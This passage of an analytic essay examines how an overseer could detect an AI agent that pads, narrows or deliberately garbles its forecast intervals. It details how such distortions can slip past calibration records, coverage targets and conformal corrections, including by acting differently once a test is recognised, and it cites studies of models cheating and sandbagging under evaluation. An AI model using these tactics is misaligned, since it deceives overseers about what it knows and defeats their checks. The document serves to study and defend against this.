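The overseer should count outcomes that fall below the interval separately from those that fall above it. Allen and colleagues call a 90% interval calibrated only if 5% of outcomes fall below it and 5% above it. This check would flag the range of 86.6 to 123.3 hours, which suits an agent that is penalized more for lateness, even though that range covers 90% of outcomes.

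### Padding that passes the test

A calibration record reveals the doubled width only because the agent's central estimate is still accurate. Suppose the agent also adds random noise, with a standard deviation of 17.3 hours, to the centre of each range. Its own errors have a standard deviation of 10 hours, so the combined errors have a standard deviation of √(10² + 17.3²) = 20 hours. The doubled range extends 1.645 × 20 = 32.9 hours to each side, so it now covers 90% of outcomes.

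The agent has garbled its information. Its ranges are calibrated but half as sharp as they could be, and an agent that really knew only this much would have the same record of hits, misses and errors. A longer record wouldn't reveal the garbling, because the ranges' actual coverage already matches their stated coverage.

A careful overseer could still detect the added noise by comparing the outcomes with the reported centres. Suppose the agent's honest estimates vary from job to job around 100 hours, with a standard deviation of 30. A reported centre of 140 is more likely to contain upward noise than downward noise, so jobs with that report will take only 130 hours on average. The agent can remove this discrepancy too, by adding noise with a standard deviation of 21.2 hours instead of 17.3 and moving each noisy centre a third of the way back towards 100. The relationship between its reports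 and the outcomes is then exactly what it would be for an agent that never had the better information. Models in the sandbagging experiments were bad at hitting a requested score, but an agent that can run code can use a random-number generator to add the right amount of noise.

Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, work out how much a calibration test allows when the forecasts are probabilities. In their example, the weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 80%. An honest forecaster therefore says 80% after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. A vaguer forecaster says only 60% or 40%. It can stay calibrated by saying 60% after two thirds of rainy days and one third of dry ones, because rain then follows a 60% forecast with probability

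2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.6

A third forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain after a rainy day and a 0% chance after a dry day. This forecaster fails the test because it does not always rain when the forecast is 100%.

For processes whose statistics are stable over time, an informed expert can provably pass a calibration test in the long run with any set of forecasts that it could make by merging its honest ones, and with no others. If the penalty for failing is large enough, the expert will choose whichever merger leads the listener to the decisions the expert likes best.

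Narrowing has no such disguise on the same questions. An agent can throw information away, but it can't add information it lacks. If it halves the width of its honest ranges, they will cover 59% of outcomes, and it could raise that figure only by making smaller errors than its belief allows. (The exception, again, is an agent that can delay a job to fit its range.)

### What a benchmark of sharpness would add

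Coverage measures how often outcomes fall within the agent's own stated ranges. To detect garbling, the overseer also needs to know how narrow a calibrated range for these jobs could be.

Allen and colleagues split the expected interval score, where lower is better, into three parts:

score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the score of the best single range that someone could use for every job. For the other two parts, imagine a statistician who redraws each range as well as possible, knowing only what the agent reported. Discrimination is how much the redrawn ranges improve on the single range. Miscalibration is how much worse the agent's actual ranges do than the redrawn ones. With honest estimates that vary by 30 hours between jobs, three agents with the same information would get these results:

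| Agent | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 130 | 89 | 0 | 41 |
| Doubles the width | 130 | 89 | 25 | 66 |
| Doubles the width and garbles carefully | 130 | 48 | 0 | 82 |

A calibration record reveals plain padding as miscalibration, which the overseer can undo because the reports still contain all the agent's information. Garbling appears only as low discrimination, which real ignorance also produces.

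A benchmark can distinguish an agent that garbles what it knows from one that doesn't know, if it shows what someone with the same information could achieve. Suppose a separate forecaster who has the same files and no stake in the decision gives calibrated ranges 33 hours wide, while the agent's are 66 hours wide. The agent is either less skilled or holding something back. The comparison doesn't show which, and separate forecasters rarely know as much about the job as the agent does.

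The overseer also has to estimate the redrawn ranges from a limited record. Allen and colleagues use a regression that assumes only that higher reported endpoints go with higher outcomes.

### Gaming a coverage target

An overseer that judges agents by coverage gives them a new reason to distort their ranges. The crudest way to reach 90% is to give an unbounded range for nine jobs and a single figure for the tenth, a version of the trick in Pinson and Tastu's example. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) describes a similar method, which returns the whole number line with probability 90% and an empty set otherwise. The paper calls this method meaningless because it reveals nothing about the data.

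Sorting the reports by width exposes the trick, since coverage is 100% among the unbounded ranges and zero among the single figures. *HappyMap* (2023) formally requires the right coverage among all cases that get the same kind of interval. But each group then needs its own record. With five groups, the overseer would need about 350 jobs to detect 80% coverage in any one of them.

An agent can also hide narrowed ranges with a milder mixture of narrow and wide ones. The strict overseer lets the agent keep a job only if the whole range is below 110 hours. The agent could state a range just inside 90 to 110 for the jobs it most wants to keep, and double its honest width on jobs where the range has no consequences. It can narrow 31% of its ranges this way and still have 90% of all its ranges contain the actual hours.

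An agent can achieve good coverage without knowing anything about its jobs. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) analyses a rule that adjusts ranges after every outcome. The agent could follow a version of this rule by always centring its range on 100 hours, adding nine hours to each side after a miss and removing one hour from each side after a hit. If job lengths have some upper limit, the width can't grow or shrink forever, so the additions and removals must roughly balance. That takes nine hits for every miss, which is 90% coverage whatever the jobs are like. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) warn in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* that correct long-run coverage doesn't guarantee informative ranges or reliable coverage at any particular moment.

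Checking average width as well as coverage can still miss misleading ranges. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical doctors who must give 60% ranges for recovery times. In past data, 60% of patients recovered within four years and 80% within five. Alice tells every patient "0 to 4 years". Bob tells a random quarter of his patients that they will recover immediately and the rest "0 to 5 years". Bob's ranges also cover 60%, and their average width is 3.75 years instead of 4.

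Bob's trick works only when a little extra width adds a lot of coverage. In the running example, if the agent gave single figures for 5% of jobs, its other ranges would have to cover 94.7%, and the average width would rise from 32.9 to 36.8 hours. Min and colleagues suggest checking whether a method gives the same range when someone repeats the question. This check would catch Bob, but it would miss an agent that used a fixed rule, such as the last digit of the job number, to choose which jobs got single figures.

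### Calibration errors that reward vagueness

Researchers have studied this problem most closely for forecasts of yes-or-no events. They call a calibration measure truthful if a forecaster gets the lowest expected error by stating the probabilities it actually believes. Most commonly used measures are not truthful.

The best-known calibration measure is the expected calibration error. It groups all forecasts with the same stated probability, takes the gap between that probability and the share of those events that happened, and averages the gaps over all forecasts. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which an honest forecaster scores badly. The forecaster knows the exact probabilities of many independent events, and these probabilities are all different and spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. If it reports them honestly, each group contains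 one event, which either happened or didn't, so the gap is at least 1/3 every time and about 0.48 on average.

Suppose a forecaster says 0.5 for each of 1,000 events, and about half of them happen. All the forecasts fall in one group, and the calibration error averages only 0.013. The forecaster looks almost perfectly calibrated, even though its forecasts don't show the overseer which events are more likely.

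Evaluators usually put similar probabilities into the same bin, which reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, because each bin of honest forecasts still has its own chance error. By the estimate in Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, an honest forecaster whose reports fill ten bins would have roughly three times the error of one that always reports 0.5.

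A forecaster that sees each outcome before its next forecast can also improve its calibration record by giving forecasts it doesn't believe. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which events come in threes: a coin toss, an event that never happens and an event that always happens. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%, and its 50% forecasts will be slightly off by chance. A strategic forecaster also says 50% for the toss, but then says 50% for the impossible event if the coin came up heads, or for the certain event if it came up tails. Exactly half of its 50% forecasts then come true. An agent can do the same with ranges. If its ranges missed the result on 5 of its first 20 jobs, it can state unbounded ranges, which can't miss, for the next 30 and finish with 5 misses in 50.

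### A proof that hedging pays

Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, prove that a measure called U-calibration rewards exaggerated uncertainty. It measures the most that any decision maker could regret following the forecasts instead of one fixed forecast chosen with hindsight. To within a factor of two, it equals twice the largest value that either of these expressions takes at any threshold α between 0 and 1:

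X₋ − αN₋ and αN₊ − X₊

N₋ is the number of forecasts below α, and X₋ is how many of those events happened. N₊ and X₊ are the same counts for forecasts above α.

Suppose 500 events each have a 1/5 chance of happening, another 500 each have a 4/5 chance, and an honest forecaster reports those probabilities. With α just above 1/5, N₋ is 500 and αN₋ is about 100. The number of the less likely events that happen is also about 100, with a standard deviation of about 9. About half the time it is higher than 100, and the forecaster gets a positive error. The same can happen at the upper end.

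Suppose the forecaster says 2/5 and 3/5 instead. With α just above 2/5, αN₋ is about 200. The error is then positive only if more than 200 of the 500 unlikely events happen, and 200 is 11 standard deviations above the expected number. By symmetry, the same holds at the upper end, and the margin is even larger at other thresholds. The hedged forecasts therefore have practically no error, although the forecaster knows they are wrong. As the number of events grows, the honest forecaster's error grows with the square root of that number, while the hedger's expected error shrinks exponentially.

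Qiao and Zhao propose step calibration instead. For each threshold, it adds up the differences between outcome and forecast for all forecasts up to that threshold, then takes the largest total in either direction. In the example, the honest forecaster's total is usually around 10. The hedger's is around 100, because it predicted that 200 of the unlikely events would happen and only about 100 did. They prove that a version that scores a random subset of the events, half of them on average, makes honesty nearly optimal when events are independent, meaning no strategy can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

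### A measure that makes honesty best

Hartline and colleagues found a measure, averaged two-bin calibration error, under which honesty is exactly optimal when a forecaster predicts independent events all at once. For each possible boundary between 0 and 1, it puts forecasts below the boundary in one bin and the rest in the other. It sums the differences between forecast and outcome within each bin, squares each total, adds the two squares, and divides by the square of the number of events. It then averages the results over all boundaries.

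The proof relies on the fact that the variances of independent events add up. Let r be the stated probability of an event, p its real probability, and y its outcome, which is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. For any one bin,

E[(Σ(r − y))²] = (Σ(r − p))² + Σp(1 − p)

The first term is zero if the forecaster is honest. The forecasts affect the second term only by determining which events fall into the bin, and the second terms for the two bins together cover every event exactly once. Moving events between bins therefore leaves the total of the second terms unchanged and can only increase the first. Ordinary binned errors divide each square by the size of its bin, which lets a forecaster lower the error by pooling all the events in one bin.

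This removes the reward for vagueness but hardly penalizes it. For 1,000 events with probabilities scattered between 1/3 and 2/3, the honest forecaster's expected error is about 0.00024, and always saying 0.5 gives 0.00025. The two errors have to be close because a calibration measure must give calibrated forecasts an error near zero in the long run, and always saying 0.5 is calibrated here. Lu and colleagues prove that under any truthful measure of this kind, a more informative calibrated forecaster never has a higher expected error than a less informative one. However, its expected error may not be noticeably lower.

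*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that when outcomes arrive one at a time, no measure can be exactly truthful if it also separates calibrated forecasts from miscalibrated ones in the long run. Suppose a series of fair coin tosses is followed by equally many events that are certain to happen. If every toss comes up tails, the forecaster's 50% forecasts for heads look badly calibrated. It can improve its record by also saying 50% for the certain events, because half of the events it gave a 50% chance will then have happened. With 20 tosses, all of them come up tails in only about one series in a million. The paper also constructs measures for which the most a forecaster can gain from dishonesty shrinks almost exponentially as the series gets longer, so the impossibility matters little in practice.

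### What carries over to intervals

All these results concern probabilities of events that someone other than the agent has chosen. When an agent states an interval, the event is that the outcome falls inside it, so the agent chooses the event.

That breaks the variance argument. Let c be the real chance that a range contains the outcome. If the overseer applies the squared error to a batch of T ranges labelled 90%, the expected result is

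[(Σ(0.9 − c))² + Σc(1 − c)] / T²

The second term now depends on what the agent reports. Honest ranges have c = 0.9, which makes the first term zero and leaves an expected error of 0.09/T. If the agent instead reports nine unbounded ranges and one single figure, c is 1 nine times and 0 once. Both terms are then zero, so the agent gets a perfect score without telling the overseer anything.

Lu and colleagues found that tests that score a classifier only on the class it rates most likely have the same flaw, because the classifier can change which class that is. They fix it by adding a small penalty for wrong answers. A penalty for misses would not fix the interval test, since the nine-to-one mixture misses no more often than honestly reported ranges do.

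The overseer can avoid this by choosing the events itself. It could ask for the probabilities that a job will take more than 90, 100 and 110 hours, and apply the two-bin measure to each threshold separately. The truthfulness proof then holds if the jobs are independent and the agent can't influence how long they take.

An agent also minimizes its expected interval score on each job by reporting honestly, but the score doesn't measure calibration. Haghtalab and colleagues point out that, under proper scoring rules in general, an honest forecaster's penalty does not shrink towards zero as the record grows. An average score of 82 could come from an honest agent with a standard deviation of 20 hours or from a garbling agent with a standard deviation of 10 hours.

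### Correcting the ranges instead

An overseer that can't trust the width of a range may still be able to correct it. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use past errors to build ranges with guaranteed coverage. Epstein and colleagues applied one of them to the models in *FermiEval*, whose ranges were far too narrow. For 90% ranges it works as follows:

1. Take n questions with known answers. For each, record how far the answer y lay outside the stated range from l to u, as s = max(l − y, y − u). If the answer was inside the range, s is negative.
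2. Sort these values from lowest to highest and pick the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 questions, that is the 90th value. Call it q.
3. Move both ends of every new range outwards by q. If q is negative, they move inwards.

The guarantee requires the old and new questions to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. The new question's s is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the old values. It has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than q, in which case the corrected range contains the answer. This holds regardless of how the model produced its ranges.

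With this correction, coverage came close to the nominal level for every model. The table shows interval scores averaged over three models. Lower scores are better.

| Nominal level | Stated ranges | Corrected ranges | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29.3 | 21.9 | 25% |
| 95% | 59.5 | 43.0 | 28% |
| 99% | 292.7 | 118.8 | 59% |

The correction helps most at the 99% level, where the models' ranges were narrowest relative to the width that level required. For GPT-4o-mini at that level, the correction also outperformed ranges built from token probabilities, scoring 109 against 191 (lower is better).

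The method corrects a constant distortion even if the overseer doesn't know its cause, so an agent gains nothing from a distortion that never varies. If the agent in the running example always doubles its width, the 90th percentile of s will be about −16.4 hours, and the correction will narrow the stated range of 67.1 to 132.9 hours back to the honest range of 83.6 to 116.4. If the agent always states 90 to 110, the correction will widen the range by 6.4 hours at each end.

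The correction has to match the form of the distortion, though. Suppose the agent doubles the width of its intervals on two kinds of job, whose durations have standard deviations of 5 and 15 hours. Moving every endpoint inwards by the same amount can give 90% coverage overall, but coverage will be about 81% on the more predictable jobs and 99% on the others. The overseer should rescale the widths instead.

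No method can guarantee 90% coverage for every kind of job without assumptions about the data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that, for continuous data, a method with such a guarantee would be no more informative than one that returns an unbounded range nine times in ten. The correction also leaves garbled ranges unchanged, because they already have the right coverage.

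### When the calibration questions end

An agent that can tell calibration questions from real jobs can exploit the correction. Suppose it wants to satisfy the strict overseer, which requires the whole corrected range to be below 110 hours. During calibration, the agent widens its ranges by 6.5 hours at each end, so the overseer learns to narrow them by the same amount. The agent then reports its honest range of 83.6 to 116.4 hours for the real job, and the overseer narrows it to about 90 to 110. The corrected range covers 68% of outcomes, even though the agent reported honestly on the real job.

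The guarantee fails because the calibration questions and the real jobs are no longer exchangeable. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the loss of coverage by how much the distribution of errors changes when a calibration question and the new question are swapped. If the agent behaves differently on 5% of new jobs, coverage can fall by at most about 4.5 percentage points. If it behaves differently on all of them, the bound may not guarantee any coverage.

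A model can also change its behaviour without acting strategically. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports that language models change their answers to the same question under pressure from other models in a group. A correction based on answers the models gave without that pressure then loses its coverage guarantee. Standard repairs for changing data don't help, because they work by detecting changes in the questions.

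The correction may change the agent's behaviour. An agent that learns the overseer subtracts 6.5 hours can start adding more. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies settings in which using a prediction rule changes the data it applies to. It proves that if this reaction is strong enough, no method based on a finite sample can guarantee useful coverage in every such setting. In some of them, the method must either miss its coverage target or return a set that includes every possible answer. If the agent's behaviour settles down, the overseer can wait for that and then calibrate.

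Alternatively, the overseer can keep calibrating indefinitely by applying the adaptive rule described above to the agent's ranges, adding nine hours to each side after every miss and removing one hour after every hit. As long as every job's outcome becomes known and the errors stay within some limit, the corrected ranges will contain the outcome 90% of the time in the long run, even if the agent keeps changing its behaviour. But this guarantee doesn't apply to any particular job, so the agent can concentrate its misses on the jobs that matter most to it.

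## How could an overseer tell a strategic interval from a mistaken one?

A record of finished jobs can show that an agent's ranges are too wide or too narrow, but not why. To find out why, the overseer can ask for the same range twice, with the same evidence, and change only what the agent gains or loses by its answer. The incentive experiments described earlier did this with single confidence figures and quiz answers. A version for intervals needs a prediction of how far the range should move, a control for wording, and jobs whose length the overseer already knows.

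### Changing only the payoffs

Suppose the overseer deducts one point for each hour of an interval's width and a fixed penalty for any miss. In the running example, where σ is 10 hours, the formula given earlier shows that the interval losing the fewest points on average is 94 to 106 hours if the penalty is 30 points, and 72.8 to 127.2 hours if it is 1,000. The overseer asks for a central 90% interval in both cases, so the honest answer is 83.6 to 116.4 hours regardless of the penalty. The table shows what different agents would report.

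| Agent | Range not scored | Miss costs 30 | Miss costs 1,000 | Miss costs someone else 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 83.6–116.4 | 83.6–116.4 | 83.6–116.4 | 83.6–116.4 |
| Honest but overconfident (σ of 5) | 91.8–108.2 | 91.8–108.2 | 91.8–108.2 | 91.8–108.2 |
| Pads from habit | 67.1–132.9 | 67.1–132.9 | 67.1–132.9 | 67.1–132.9 |
| Minimizes its points | 83.6–116.4 | 94–106 | 72.8–127.2 | 83.6–116.4 |
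| Widens at any mention of a penalty | 83.6–116.4 | 80–120 | 80–120 | 80–120 |

The last column controls for wording. Its prompt contains the same sentence and number, but the charge falls on a contractor working on another job. An agent that still widens its range is reacting to talk of penalties, not to its own payoff. The control matters because extra background alone widened models' intervals by about a fifth in *Predictive Credit*.

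An overseer needs to test more than one wording of each payoff. Chaudhary (2026), in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, gave older models the same test questions and changed the stated consequence of a high score. A plain, hand-written threat barely changed their accuracy, while more elaborate versions of the same threat lowered it sharply on most tasks. An overseer who tried only the plain version would have concluded that the models ignored the consequence.

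A flat result could also mean that the agent can't work out which range loses the fewest points, or that points don't affect its answers. The overseer can check whether the agent can do the arithmetic by adding a condition that openly tells it to lose as few points as possible. If the range still doesn't change, the other conditions provide little evidence about honesty.

The agent's belief must also stay the same across charges, which is harder to ensure. The prompt should explain that the overseer drew the charge at random, so a high charge is not evidence about the job. Separate copies of the agent should answer under each charge, with the same files and the same limit on reasoning.

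The overseer can test the agent on finished jobs from its own archive, whose lengths are known, and show it only the files that existed before each job started. The archive has to be private, or the agent may have seen the answers in training. If a higher penalty made the agent learn more about the jobs, the midpoints of its ranges should move closer to the true lengths. If the penalty only made the agent rethink how uncertain it was, coverage should move towards 90%. An agent that minimizes its points keeps the same midpoints, but its coverage rises from about 45% under the low penalty to 99% under the high one.

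If the agent does minimize its points, the overseer can even recover its belief. For two charges C₁ and C₂, the earlier formula for the best half-width h implies

h₁² − h₂² = 2σ² ln(C₁/C₂)

Here the half-widths are about 27.2 and 6.0 hours, which gives a σ of 10. A third charge would check this, since a charge of 100 should produce a half-width of 16.6 hours. The method works only if the belief is normal and the agent optimizes fully, so a poor fit at the third charge would be a reason to distrust the estimate of σ.

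The test needs fewer jobs than a coverage record because the overseer compares widths directly instead of waiting for misses. If the width varies by about 30% each time the agent is asked, the overseer would need about 30 jobs to detect a change from 83.6–116.4 to 80–120, with the same error rates as in the earlier calculation. Detecting that much padding from coverage alone takes about 150 jobs.

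### When the agent recognises the test

An agent that realises what the overseer is measuring can give its honest range whatever penalty the test applies, and distort the range only on real tasks. This is the test's main weakness, and it seems to be getting worse.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured substantially raised its success rate if the description was correct and substantially lowered it if the description was wrong. On this evidence, an agent guessing the purpose of a test is a greater danger than an agent suspecting that it is in one.

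A weaker hint may be enough to change a newer model's behaviour. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) ran a quick experiment with a task that invited cheating, and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. peralice calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single environment.

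In the payoff test, the overseer has good evidence of strategic distortion if the agent's range follows its own charge but not the contractor's. An unchanged range is weaker evidence of honesty, because the agent may have recognized the test. The test can also raise false alarms, because an agent could think the prompt is testing how well it plays a scoring game and distort its range to comply. Any description of the purpose should therefore be identical under every charge.

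The overseer can make the test harder to recognise by running it on real work. If half of the company's contracts carry a flat fee for a missed date and half do not, and the overseer assigns jobs to contracts at random, the agent sees nothing unusual. But each job then has only one payoff, so the overseer has to compare different jobs. If honest widths vary by about 50% between jobs, the overseer would need about 80 jobs under each type of contract to detect the same padding, and would have to accept any distorted ranges in the meantime.

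### Company managers before they trade

Researchers have for years looked for strategic ranges in company managers' earnings forecasts. A manager can publish a range, say $0.90 to $1.30 a share, and later buy or sell the company's shares. Precise forecasts move the share price more than vague ones. A manager about to sell wants a high price, so he gains by stating good news precisely and bad news vaguely. A manager about to buy gains by doing the opposite.

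Cheng, Luo and Yue (2013), in *Managerial Incentives and Management Forecast Precision*, studied 10,799 management forecasts from 1999 to 2006. Before managers sold shares, they gave narrower ranges for good news and wider ranges for bad news than at other times. Both effects reversed before they bought shares. A general habit of giving narrow or wide ranges can't explain this pattern, because its direction depends on both the news and the trade. The study also controlled for signs of how uncertain the managers' information was.

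An overseer can copy this reversal by choosing at random between the lenient and the strict rule and announcing the choice. An agent that pads its ranges out of habit will give the same width under both rules. An agent that wants to keep the database job will widen its range under the lenient rule and narrow it under the strict one, and an agent that wants to lose the job will do the opposite.

The managers' incentives had a stronger effect when the managers gained from being vague. Cheng and colleagues had predicted this, because a narrow range is more likely to turn out wrong. The effect was also stronger where investors had trouble judging how much the managers knew, and weaker in companies with many institutional investors, who monitor managers more closely. An overseer of AI agents might therefore look first for intervals that agents have widened, starting with jobs where it has no estimate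 of its own.

These studies can't observe what the managers believed, and honest uncertainty also affects the ranges. *The Roles That Forecast Surprise and Forecast Error Play* reports that, across 16,872 forecasts, ranges were wider when the news was more surprising and when the forecast turned out less accurate. Higher stakes may also make people more careful. According to *The timing of insider trading and management forecast credibility*, executives issue more accurate and more conservative forecasts before selling shares because they fear lawsuits. That finding is about accuracy and optimism, not width, so it is compatible with the pattern in Cheng and colleagues, but it weakens the simple view that managers talk up the share price before a sale.

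Hayward and Fitza (2017), in *Pseudo-Precision?*, separated motive from belief in another way, by studying managers' forecasts after setbacks such as missed earnings targets or badly received acquisitions. A setback should make managers less confident, and so widen their honest ranges, but it also gives them a reason to look in control. The forecasts became more precise, which favours the explanation that managers wanted to look in control. An overseer could likewise check whether an agent narrows its ranges after a visible miss. It would have to rule out that the agent had learned something from the miss, again by checking whether the midpoints became more accurate.

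A range can also be both strategic and mistaken. Call, Hribar and colleagues (2023), in *Corporate Managers' Perspectives on Forward-Looking Guidance*, surveyed 357 managers. Of those asked, 60% said their private expectation was above the midpoint of the published range and fewer than 7% said it was below, so most knowingly left themselves a cushion. Yet almost 90% were at least 70% confident that the result would fall inside the range, though results at their own companies had done so only 31% of the time. An overseer who proved that an agent's range included a strategic cushion would still not know whether the rest of the range was well judged.

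### Asking for the same belief in different ways

An agent that distorts one estimate may fail to adjust related estimates to match. The overseer can ask separate copies of the agent for 50%, 90% and 99% intervals, or for the probability that the job will take more than 110 hours, and check whether the answers are consistent with each other.

Suppose the agent narrows its 90% interval to 90–110 hours for the strict overseer, while other copies give honest intervals at the other two levels, 93.3–106.7 and 74.2–125.8 hours. The 50% interval puts half the probability within 6.7 hours of the midpoint, and the 90% interval puts another 40% between 6.7 and 10 hours from it. The average probability per hour would then have to be about 1.7 times as high in that outer range as it is closer to the midpoint. A belief with two peaks could produce this pattern, but it would be an odd belief to hold about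 one database job.

Widening is harder to catch. If the agent states 80–120 hours as its 90% interval and the other two are honest, the implied probability falls steadily from the midpoint outwards. The three intervals could come from a belief with somewhat heavier tails than a normal distribution, which is sensible for software work.

The probability question is another check on narrowing. An agent that states 90–110 hours implies a 5% chance of running past 110, while its honest answer to the question would be 16%. But an agent may contradict itself without any motive, since some models and many people give intervals of nearly the same width whatever confidence level they are asked for. The overseer should therefore compare the contradictions on jobs where the agent has a stake with those on jobs where it has none.

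All these checks fail against an agent that misreports consistently. An agent that wants to state 90–110 can pretend that its standard deviation is 6.1 hours instead of 10 and answer every question using that false figure. It would give a 50% interval of 95.9–104.1 and a 5% chance of running past 110, and its answers would not contradict each other. Copies that can't communicate could still choose the same false figure if they all know the overseer's line is at 110, because each can work out which figure just satisfies it. The overseer should therefore hide the line from the copies that answer the extra questions.

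A copy of the agent that has the same files but gains nothing from the decision can show what the agent would say without a motive. If such copies repeatedly give ranges near 83.6–116.4 and the agent states 70–130, the agent's stake probably explains the difference. This test detects even an agent that misreports consistently, unless the copies recognise the arrangement or share the agent's preference.

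The copies also have to share the agent's history. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked the open model Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then to choose again, often with advice from a supposed second model. Although Gemma had nothing to gain by keeping its first answer, it switched less often when the prompt showed that answer (13.1% of the time) than when the prompt hid it (32.5%).

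An agent that gave a range on Monday may defend it on Wednesday for the same reason, while a fresh copy of the agent looks at the new evidence and gives a wider range. To compare them fairly, the overseer has to show the Monday range to both or hide it from both.

### Actions as evidence

In the earlier example, an overseer could infer that the agent's stated interval of 70 to 130 hours was strategic because the agent scheduled its sub-tasks around a limit of 116. That inference assumes that models normally act on the confidence they state, but they often don't.

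*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers asked for each model's confidence in future events from the forecasting site Metaculus, then gave it the market odds and $100 to bet, stressing that it should bet according to its beliefs. A model that thinks an event is more likely than the odds imply should bet on it. No model bet on the side its own confidence favoured more than 79% of the time, and several, including the GPT models, bet on the other side more often than not.

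Poor understanding of betting doesn't explain this, because six of the seven models chose the right side every time in a warm-up with a fair coin. Random mistakes don't explain it either, because the models mostly bet on the same sides after Pal and colleagues changed the goal from maximizing money to maximizing its logarithm, which makes a bettor more cautious.

The models' other actions matched their stated confidence only loosely. On trivia questions, they sometimes didn't call a search tool they knew to be reliable, even when their confidence was near zero. When a user told them they were wrong, they sometimes abandoned high-confidence answers and defended low-confidence ones. Better calibration hardly predicted closer agreement between confidence and action.

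This limits what an overseer can conclude from one contradiction. If models with no motive contradict themselves at least 21% of the time, then even if a strategic agent always did so, a contradiction would raise the odds of strategy by a factor of at most 1/0.21, or about 4.8. An overseer who thought there was a 10% chance that the agent was strategic should go no higher than 35%. (The 21% comes from bets on single events, and newer agents scheduling their own work may be more consistent. In the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated.)

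Pal and colleagues consider two explanations for the gap and think both probably contribute. The usual ways of asking for confidence may miss the belief that guides a model's actions, or a model may have no fixed confidence that it uses across settings. If the second explanation is right, a schedule is no closer to the agent's real belief than its stated range is, because both are just answers produced in different settings.

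An overseer can check whether the mismatch between the model's stated range and its schedule changes with the payoff. If the two conflict equally often under every payoff, the mismatch is probably a general weakness of the model. If the schedule keeps allowing for 116 hours while the stated range widens as the penalty for a miss increases, the payoff is affecting only the range.

Attaching a penalty to the action can make it more informative, but also turns it into a report. Suppose the agent reserves machines and loses 1 point for every idle hour and 19 for every hour it runs short. Its best reservation is then the 95th percentile of its belief, 116.4 hours. Apart from the length of the job, which the reservation can't change, these losses equal the upper half of the interval score. The overseer is therefore using a proper scoring rule to ask for the interval's upper end again, and an agent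 that values the decision more than the points can distort this answer too.

### Looking inside the model

An overseer with access to a model's activations, the numbers it computes while working, doesn't have to rely on the model's own reports. Researchers train small classifiers called probes to predict from these activations whether an answer will be right. Some probes do this before the model has written its answer, and their predictions are more accurate than the model's stated confidence.

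A probe is trained to find patterns that go with right answers, and the model may contain those patterns without using them. Such a result therefore doesn't prove that the model knows more than it reports.

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, partly avoid this problem by locating uncertainty without using information about which answers were right. For each of a set of words that express doubt or certainty, they find the direction in the model's activations that would make the model more likely to say that word. Subtracting the certainty directions from the doubt directions gives four scales, for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. They measure the model's position on these scales at the end of its reasoning and combine it with the spread of its output probabilities.

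On three reasoning models and four benchmarks, the combined score predicted wrong answers better than established methods did. It also carried over to new tasks more reliably than methods trained on right and wrong answers. When Braun and colleagues pushed a model's activations along these directions, its responses became hesitant and less confident, even on simple questions. The directions therefore affect what the model does, which most probes cannot establish.

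Some researchers distinguish the uncertainty a model can put into words from the uncertainty in its output probabilities, and cite evidence that the two carry different information. A stated range could therefore agree with one and contradict the other without the model being dishonest. The gap between GPT-4o-mini's stated ranges and those built from its token probabilities may be an example.

Nor do these methods produce a range in hours. To get one, the overseer could train a probe on jobs of known length, in a setting where the agent has no stake, to predict how far off the agent's midpoint will be. It could convert that into a 90% width and compare it with the stated width under each payoff:

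| Explanation | Not scored: probe / stated (hours) | Misses charged: probe / stated (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor translation into a range | 33 / 66 | 33 / 66 |
| Strategic distortion | 33 / 33 | 33 / 66 |
| Changed belief | 33 / 33 | 66 / 66 |

An overseer can't tell strategy from poor translation into words by looking at the gap under one payoff, since the first two rows both show 33 against 66. The overseer has to see whether the gap changes with the payoff. The probe also gives the overseer some way to check that the belief stayed fixed, which is the hardest part of the payoff test.

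The check depends on the probe's accuracy. Mentioning penalties could shift the activations enough to mislead a probe trained on prompts that don't mention them, and directions built from words of doubt may respond to a prompt about risk even if the model's knowledge hasn't changed. The wording control helps here too, because a probe whose prediction changes when the charge falls on the contractor is responding to the wording. Most customers of closed models can't see the activations, so this evidence is mainly available to developers and to users of open models.

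### Written reasoning

Reading the agent's written reasoning is simpler and sometimes enough to tell. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, described deliberately widening its interval in its reasoning. Such an explicit admission is strong evidence that an interval is strategic, but finding none is only weak evidence of a mistake, and that evidence is becoming weaker.

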